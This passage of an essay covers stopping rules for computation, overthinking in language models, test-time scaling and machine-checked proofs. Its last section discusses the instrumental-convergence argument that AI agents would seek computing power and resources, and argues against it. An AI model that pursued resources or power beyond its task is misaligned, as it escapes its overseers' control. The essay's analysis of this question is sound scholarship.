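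*Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) shows that looking one step ahead is optimal if the expected improvement never grows as the answer gets better and the value lost by taking each step never falls. Horvitz and Breese's example meets these conditions, but the lemmas don't, because the first check makes the second one valuable. The paper also cites a real program for calculating probabilities, whose expected improvement is flat in the short run but substantial later.

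Looking two steps ahead solves the problem with the lemmas, but no fixed number of steps is always enough. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter on the mathematics of stopping, gives an example in which someone estimates the average rate of a rare event and pays a little for each observation. Someone who looks only one or two observations ahead would stop before making any. But it is better to make one observation and then, depending on the result, either stop or continue to the 41st.

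### Better stopping rules

Hay and colleagues tested a rule that considers any number of further computations, as long as they all concern the same option. That rule would be enough for the two lemmas, since both checks concern the bet. In simulations with 25 options, it clearly did better than a rule that looks only one step ahead. The one-step rule soon reached a point where no single computation could change the choice, and reducing the penalty for each computation then hardly helped.

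They also found that the best plan may have no limit on how long it runs. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and a second succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, each rate being equally likely. The agent can simulate the second option using little computation. Whenever the simulations have produced equal numbers of successes and failures, the agent knows exactly as much as it did at the start, so if simulating was worthwhile then, it still is. In an unlucky case, the agent can use more computation than the decision was worth.

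Hay and colleagues proved, however, that the average number of computations under the best plan can't exceed the value of knowing everything relevant divided by the cost of one computation. For the lemmas, knowing everything would be worth 0.08, so the limit is an average of four checks.

Stopping early on one decision can also improve others. Hay and colleagues modified a Go program so that it stopped running simulations for a move when a bound on the value of another simulation fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. The program also used these bounds to choose which moves to simulate. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of games against the version using ordinary UCT. Some of this gain came from better choices of what to simulate, so the result doesn't measure the benefit of stopping alone.

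Hansen and Zilberstein distinguish between fixing an anytime algorithm's running time in advance and checking its progress along the way. A fixed time works well if progress is predictable. Otherwise, their program divides time into steps and answer quality into levels, and estimates from past runs how likely the answer is to move from one level to another. It then works backwards from the last step, as in the lemma example, to decide whether to continue at each combination of time and quality.

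The main practical difficulty is that a program often can't measure how good its current answer is. Hansen and Zilberstein use the example of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. A route of length 250 could be the best possible in one problem and two and a half times the shortest length in another. The program has to estimate the quality from something it can observe, and how well its stopping rule works depends on how accurate that estimate is.

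An agent can sometimes keep thinking while it acts, instead of stopping first. In *Planning Time to Think*, Cserna, Ruml and Frank (2017) describe a planner that moves more slowly when the extra thinking time seems worth the delay, as a driver might slow down to read a map before an exit.

### Thinking about how long to think

Working out whether to keep thinking also takes time. An agent could ask whether that calculation is worth doing, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on without end. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Thinking Ahead*, call this the "how-to-decide-how-to-decide" paradox.

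Horvitz and Breese respond by using a calculation that takes a small, fixed amount of time and counting that time in the total. In their example, finding the best stopping time takes 0.01 seconds, which lowers the net value by 0.0004. An agent that would otherwise have run for 20 seconds gains about 0.17 by stopping at the right time. The calculation is worthwhile here, but it is this quick only because the agent already knows k and c.

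Metareasoning can be worth far more time than that. Suppose that planning for t seconds reduces the time needed to solve a problem from 100 seconds to 100/(1 + t) seconds. The total is shortest with nine seconds of planning and ten of solving, so nearly half of the time should go to planning. Horvitz and Breese give the general rule for such cases, which is to plan until another second of planning saves only one second of work.

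Another reply is to compute the stopping rule before the program runs, as Hansen and Zilberstein do, so that during the run the program only has to look up whether to continue. The designers still have to decide how much effort to put into the rule, but they can spread that effort over thousands of uses.

Bolton and Faure-Grimaud suggest that people can act on their best guess when a problem becomes overwhelming. In their model, an investor can think about future decisions before investing or leave them until they come up. Full planning is best when there are very few possible futures, thinking through some of them is best when there are more, and investing at once is best when there are very many. But they found this by solving the larger problem that is supposed to be too hard for the investor. Their result shows that a simple habit can be a good one, but it doesn't explain how the investor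 would know that.

Russell and Subramanian's idea of bounded optimality avoids this regress by judging the whole program. A program that spends too long deciding whether to think will do worse than one that spends less, whether or not either can justify its rule for stopping. This seems to be the right answer, because an agent can stop at a good time even though no agent can support every decision to stop with further reasoning.

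Finding a good program remains difficult, partly because better estimates of the value of computation take a lot of computation themselves. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) extends these estimates to later actions and to the effect of possible future computations. This makes them more accurate, but the large amount of computation required limits their immediate practical use.

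### Training language models to reason only when it helps

A language model can learn a stopping rule in training, when the right answers are available, and then use it on questions where they aren't. An early example is De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, who rewarded a model for each chain of reasoning by

log P(right answer, given the reasoning) − log P(right answer, without reasoning) − γ × length.

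The probabilities come from the model itself, and γ sets the penalty for each token. In each round of training, the model wrote four chains per question. The researchers kept the chains with above-average rewards and trained the original model on them.

The table compares their method with STaR, an earlier one that trains on reasoning that led to a right answer, regardless of length.

| Model | Accuracy with STaR | Accuracy with the new reward | Tokens with STaR | Tokens with the new reward |
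|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.4% | 50.1% | 223 | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 63.5% | 215 | 146 |

The method reduced token use by 23% with the smaller model and 32% with the larger one. The gains in accuracy are less certain, because each figure had a margin of error of about two percentage points. The training shortened answers and also widened the difference in length between answers to easy and hard questions. Both models were small and wrote only a few hundred tokens, so the savings may not carry over to current reasoning models.

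The reward also differs from the value of computation. Reasoning that raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 4% gets the same reward as reasoning that raises it from 20% to 80%, because both multiply it by four. But De Sabbata and colleagues tested the models by always taking the most likely next token, so a rise from 1% to 4% would usually leave the answer wrong.

### Length penalties and credit for parts of a chain

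A length penalty discourages long responses, so it should reduce token use. It can raise accuracy only if some of the reasoning it removes was leading to wrong answers. Ordinary training can't easily target that reasoning, because it penalizes every token equally when the final answer is wrong, including tokens that led to a right answer before the model abandoned it.

*Know When to Stop*, from July 2026, proposes DASH, a method that assigns credit to each part of a chain separately. DASH divides the chain wherever the model states an answer, rewards the parts that lead to a right answer and penalises those that lead to a wrong one. The reward shrinks each time the model repeats the same right answer. The table shows the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model on four sets of hard mathematics problems.

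| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 55.65% |
| GRPO, a standard method | 56.95% |
| GRPO with a bonus for short right answers | 56.88% |
| GRPO with DASH | 57.48% |
| Dr. GRPO, which corrects a length bias in GRPO | 58.13% |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 59.45% |

DASH raised average accuracy by 1.3 points over Dr. GRPO alone without shortening the answers, which were 0.03% longer. The model abandoned its approach 41% less often and detected contradictions slightly more often.

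The improvement was uneven. Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 62.2% to 65.3% but lowered it on AIME 2025 from 50.3% to 47.5%. Each contest has only 30 problems, and differences of this size could come from chance variation between training runs. The results with GRPO are more convincing, because adding DASH improved average accuracy for all three models tested, by 0.5, 1.5 and 4.1 points. All the tests were in mathematics, where a program can easily recognise and check an intermediate answer.

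The bonus for short answers barely changed average accuracy and lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 61.8% to 58.5%. Yet when the researchers removed the part of DASH that penalises long stretches leading to a wrong answer, average accuracy fell from 57.5% to 55.3%. So the effect of a length penalty seems to depend on where in the chain it applies.

### Comparing stopping rules with the answer key

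A program can also control when a model stops reasoning without changing the model. Guan, Li and colleagues compared the main ways of doing this on six open models in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (October 2026). Each model wrote 16 chains of reasoning for each of 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. The researchers cut each chain about every 256 tokens and had the model write 16 answers from each cut.

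The models averaged 71.8% accuracy and 8,281 tokens of reasoning. On average, 64.3% of the tokens came after accuracy first reached its measured peak, and accuracy at the end of the chain was 9.0 percentage points below that peak.

MATH-500 had a larger share of wasted tokens than multiple-choice science questions but a smaller loss of accuracy. On MATH-500, 79% of the tokens came after accuracy peaked, and accuracy then fell by 1.8 points. For the science questions, the figures were 61% and 17.0 points. Later steps mostly left accuracy unchanged, but as the chains grew longer, falls became more common relative to rises.

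The 9-point loss is probably an overestimate, because choosing the cut with the highest measured accuracy as the peak favors cuts that scored well by luck (the optimizer's curse). Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is 70% at all 32 cuts in a chain. With 16 answers per cut, the highest measured accuracy will be about 91% on average, so the model will seem to lose 21 points when it has lost nothing. The effect is smaller on questions that a model nearly always gets right or wrong. Guan and colleagues found that the measured loss would have been 11.1 points with only four answers per cut, so it would probably fall below 9 with more than 16.

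They then calculated how well a stopper with the answer key could do given different choices. For comparison, answers from the complete chains were right 72.3% of the time.

| What the stopper can choose | Highest accuracy | Tokens needed to match complete chains |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning or none, for each question | About 73% | 71.4% |
| A token limit for each question | About 76% | 35.0% |
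| A stopping point for each chain | About 81% | 14.2% |

Deciding only whether to reason at all could save more than a quarter of the tokens, but it would add less than a percentage point of accuracy, even if the answer key guided the choice. This result is fairly reliable because it compares only two averages of 256 answers for each question. The 81% ceiling is much less reliable because it depends on picking the best cut in each chain from only 16 answers per cut. Some of the difference between the two ceilings is therefore noise, though stopping each chain separately should also raise accuracy.

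Practical rules have to work from clues. Guan and colleagues adapted one published method for each kind of choice:

- ThinkSwitcher predicts from the question how accurate the model will be with and without reasoning.
- Predictive Scheduling predicts how many tokens the question needs.
- ThinkBrake stops when the model is almost as likely to end its reasoning as to continue.

All three did worse than one could do by making the same kind of choice with the answer key. The comparison also favored them, because it counted only the reasoning tokens they kept and not the computation they used to decide when to stop.

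Caldarella and colleagues' simpler rule stopped models once the answer had stayed the same for five lines. It saved tokens but lowered accuracy. The rule resembles looking one computation ahead, because it treats a stretch without change as a sign that nothing more will change. But an answer can also stay the same while the model is still working towards a correction, just as the first lemma leaves the choice unchanged but makes the second one worth checking.

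## Whether these effects limit the demand for computation

An agent can protect itself from free computation without a perfect stopping rule, because it can leave the computation unused. That is the core of the argument that search pathology and overthinking set no limit on how much computation a rational agent should want:

1. An agent with more computation can run whatever it would have run with less, and ignore the rest.
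2. It can therefore choose between its old method and any new ones, and it does at least as well as before if it chooses the best.
3. So the best achievable value never falls as free computation grows. If results get worse, the fault is in the method.

F(c) is the highest average value that any program can achieve with at most c units of computation. Like the best program's accuracy in the board-splitting game, F(c) can stay level as c increases but can't fall. Economists call the assumption in the first step free disposal, meaning that you can throw away what you don't need without penalty.

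Good's theorem is about what an agent expects from its own thinking, and it requires calibrated estimates. F(c) depends only on which programs exist, so the free-disposal argument is very hard to deny. But the argument is also less useful, because the agent can't use it to identify the best program.

### Keeping the first answer

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, report a case in which the freedom to discard extra attempts (free disposal) led to worse results. They gave five inexpensive reasoning models 100 programming problems each. When a model wrote three programs for a problem, read them all and picked one, it did worse than with a single attempt. This was mostly because it often failed to name a usable choice, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer.

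They then applied other rules to the same stored programs:

| How the final program was chosen | Correct out of 500 | Change from a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The model picks, and no pick counts as wrong | 376 | −8.6 points |
| The model picks, and without a pick the first program stands | 437 | +3.6 points |
| The program that passes the most public examples | 453 | +6.8 points |

Keeping the first program when the model failed to pick one took no extra computation and turned a loss into a gain. Choosing by the public examples, which are sample inputs and outputs that come with each problem, took less computation because the model no longer had to judge. It also left little room for improvement, because at least one of the three programs was correct in only 457 cases.

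This remedy works because a program that nobody submits has no effect. Yang and colleagues also tested 160 tasks in which an agent operates apps and can't take back a bad action. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 78 of these tasks when it worked normally and 55 when it stopped to review its work after every two steps. The agent could have decided beforehand to skip the reviews, but it couldn't try both approaches and keep the better result.

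### When an agent can't ignore the extra computation

The second step of the argument assumes that the agent can tell which method is better. Suppose a quick method is right 80% of the time and a long one 70%. An agent that has enough computation to run either and picks one at random will be right 75% of the time, which is worse than when it had only enough to run the quick one.

To avoid this, the agent needs to know only that the quick method does better on average, not which answer is right on each question. It can learn this by testing both methods on questions with known answers, but it will rank them wrongly about 30% of the time if it tries each on ten questions, and about 5% of the time with 100. Learning which method is better is hardest when the questions are unfamiliar or their answers never become known.

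A program may also always use all the computation it gets. If a minimax program always searches as deep as it can in the time available, a faster computer can make it play Pearl's game worse. Limiting the search to one move would avoid this, but an owner who can't change the program would be right to refuse a faster computer, even a free one.

Language models can have the same problem. The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Fable 5.2 to draw a pelican riding a bicycle at each of its five effort settings. The second-highest setting produced the best drawing. At the highest, the model used 128,000 tokens on reasoning and ran out before it produced an image. Willison tried each setting only once, and he describes the failure as a bug. But the user could choose a lower setting, so the user and the model together had free disposal even though the model didn't stop in time on its own.

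Failed attempts in a model's chain of reasoning can harm later ones, but a program can run the extra reasoning in a separate copy of the model and then delete it. People have a harder time ignoring a conclusion once they have reached it, so they may have to take precautions before they reach it.

None of these cases refutes the claim about F(c), because the set always includes a program that doesn't use the extra computation. But they show that a particular agent may be unable to find or run that program, and such an agent can be better off with less computation. An agent may also do better without the ability to compute if rivals would respond to that ability, as the buyer of the painting did.

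The argument also doesn't apply when computation costs money. In Yang and colleagues' tests on 60 competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 with one attempt each, at about 5 cents per problem, and 52 when it wrote three answers and picked one, at 18 cents. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one attempt each, at 10 cents. The extra computation improved Flash's answers, but anyone with access to both models would have solved more problems for less money with Opus. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, which are about half as high, Flash's three attempts cost slightly less than one by Opus, so they are a reasonable choice for someone on a tight budget.

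### How steeply the best value rises

Even if more computation never lowers decision quality, it can improve it very little. How much computation an agent should use therefore depends on how much each additional unit improves decisions compared with its price.

Suppose accuracy rises by two percentage points whenever computation doubles. Gaining ten points then takes 32 times as much computation. If a right answer is worth V, computation costs p per unit, and accuracy is α + β ln c, the agent should maximise

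V(α + β ln c) − pc.

The best amount of computation is c = βV/p, where V is the value of a right answer and p is the price of computation. A gain of two percentage points per doubling means that β is about 0.029, so if a right answer is worth $10, the agent should spend 29 cents on each question. That figure doesn't depend on the price of computation, so the agent should buy twice as much when the price halves. Even with steeply diminishing returns, the amount worth buying keeps growing as prices fall or stakes rise, until accuracy is close to 100%.

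*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports roughly this pattern in competitive programming, where accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of reasoning length. The researchers measured this during training, so some of the gain may come from the training rather than the length. Longer chains also required much more computation. At an average of 100,000 tokens per answer, a single training step took about four hours on 256 processors. To go further, the researchers divided the reasoning among parallel threads, each of which checked and revised its own work.

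Drawing more samples has the same limit for agents as for mathematics problems. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 with up to 16 attempts per task. The gains from majority voting had begun to shrink by eight attempts, and no selection method tested, even with GPT-5 as the judge, picked a correct attempt on every task that had one. Comparing attempts in pairs was less accurate than voting but improved faster with more attempts, so it might do better with more than 16.

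The kind of sample matters as well as the number. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a system for visual puzzles that first explores several ideas, then writes candidate solutions and checks them against worked examples. Extra candidates seemed to help less and less, and the researchers concluded that exploring a wider range of ideas would be a better use of computation.

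Checking takes computation too. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the total computation for k candidates as k(Cₚ + Cᵥ) + Cₒ, where Cₚ is the computation used to produce one candidate, Cᵥ the computation used to check it, and Cₒ the computation used for coordination. If checking an answer takes as much computation as producing it and coordination takes a negligible amount, the computation needed for 16 unchecked answers is enough for only eight checked ones. Yang and colleagues point out that few earlier studies counted the computation used for checking, which makes sampling appear to need less computation than it does.

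More computation can improve the checking itself. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models judged individual steps in solutions to hard mathematics problems. Longer reasoning raised gpt-oss-20B's score from 59.7 to 70.9 and gpt-oss-120B's from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking the best of up to 16 short judgments from the smaller model hardly helped. According to the researchers, a checker has to work through the steps in order, so many short judgments can't replace one long one.

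Letting a checker read several answers together can also help. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) compares a checker that reads 16 answers to a contest problem at once with one that reads them separately. The researchers combined accuracy over a range of waiting times into one score. Reading the answers together raised that score by 3% to 13%, depending on where the researchers divided the reasoning.

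Training a better evaluator before deployment may be the most valuable of these investments. In the competitive programming study, the researchers trained a model to judge programs before training it to write them. This raised accuracy at every reasoning length, whereas longer reasoning only moves a model along the same curve of accuracy against reasoning length.

These studies used different models and tasks, so we can't rank the four uses of computation by their figures, but their findings are fairly consistent. More candidates help as long as something can pick out the good ones. When nothing can, better checking helps more than another candidate.

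The returns to more reasoning look weaker for agents. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Kapoor and others in which higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. Because that count includes ties, it is better evidence that accuracy stays flat than that it falls.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Machine-checked mathematics comes closest to making free disposal automatic. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a computer checks every step. A failed attempt can't displace a proof that has passed, so further search can't reduce the stock of proved results.

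In the summer of 2026, an employee of Anthropic who isn't a mathematician asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function, which determine how the primes are distributed, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. The employee told it to try again, and about 60 copies of the model, working together for a day and a half, raised the proved share to 67.2%.

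The two sessions used 31 million tokens. The 650 failures added to that total but did not weaken the 41.6% result. They also show how hard it can be to judge the slope in advance, since someone who extrapolated from the first session would have expected nothing from the second. Checking one lemma looks worthless in the same way to an agent that considers only one check at a time. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude.

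Checking that proof, which runs to 17 million lines of Lean, took far less work by computer than it would have by hand. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written checker accepted all of it in under 28 minutes. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate set of checks on other computers, which also found no errors.

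Even here, the checker protects only against invalid proofs, and a valid proof may prove the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because in Lean the natural numbers include zero. No search could prove that false version, but a long search might well prove a misstated theorem that is easier than the intended one. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that the code did. Lean has also had a bug that affected the soundness of its checks.

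The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addresses both risks. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves the hypothesis exactly as Lean's mathematical library states it, and experts had already vetted that statement. Several checkers accepted the proof, and two of them are formally verified never to accept a false proof.

Suppose an agent's first attempt at a problem is right 70% of the time, and each of three later attempts is right 60% of the time, independently. If the attempts are proofs and a perfect checker is available, the agent ends with a correct proof 98% of the time, but most decisions have no such checker.

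Now suppose that the attempts are opinions on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a merger will succeed, and that nothing can check them. An agent that keeps its first opinion is right 70% of the time, but its accuracy falls to 60% if it thinks longer and always adopts its latest opinion. The best possible rule is to change its mind only when all three later opinions disagree with the first, which raises its accuracy to 72%. By the free-disposal argument, the best achievable value can't fall with more thinking, but here it rises by only two percentage points for four times the thinking.

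### Computing power as an instrumental goal

Some writers on AI expect capable agents with almost any goal to seek more computing power. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems would tend to improve themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracted this. In a 2008 talk, he reasoned that a more efficient algorithm improves a system's performance from then on. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that a robot whose only goal is to play chess will develop the subgoal of getting more computational resources, because it needs them to run its algorithms.

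In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that some intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. One of his examples is cognitive enhancement, or improving rationality and intelligence.

Search pathology shows that this benefit isn't automatic. Chess is a favourable example because deeper search clearly helps there. If the robot played Pearl's game by minimax, more computing power would often make it play worse, and a better rule for combining values would help it more. Pathology is therefore a reason to distinguish computing power from better cognition, and it makes better cognition the more valuable of the two for an agent with bad methods. Pathology may not reduce the demand for computing power much, though, because finding better methods and training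 better evaluators also take a lot of computation.

Bostrom's qualifications limit the thesis more than search pathology does. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and an agent may prefer less intelligence if having more would take extra time or storage. He gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

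He also describes how demand could be unlimited even with a nearly flat curve. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check that it had counted correctly. Each check would help less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. This is the free-disposal argument with a slight upward slope added, but if the remaining chance of a mistake is one in a billion, even a tiny downside makes the next check a bad idea.

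Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the instrumental convergence thesis conflates several claims. Something may help an agent achieve its goals without the agent pursuing it, and an agent may pursue it without going to catastrophic lengths. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that the leading arguments for instrumental convergence don't establish the strongest claim, that many agents would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

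The free-disposal argument is too weak to support even the weakest of these claims. It implies only that free computation can't lower the best achievable value, while the weakest claim requires that computation raise it. To predict that an agent will seek more computation, we also need to know how much the computation would raise that value, what the agent must give up for it, and what else the agent values.

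The slope also depends on the goal. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats instrumental convergence as holding only under certain conditions, and cites work arguing that agents with different goals may naturally pursue different intermediate strategies. An agent that only has to add 2 and 3 has no use for a data centre, but one trying to solve open problems in mathematics could use a very large one.

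Pathology might even increase the demand for computation, because how much computation an agent seeks depends on what it expects to gain. The agent that overrated its check on a conjecture would give up as much as 0.025 to run the check, and then lose 0.05 by acting on the result. An agent that doesn't know it overthinks has no reason to want less computation, and if it blames its bad decisions on too little thought, it will want more.
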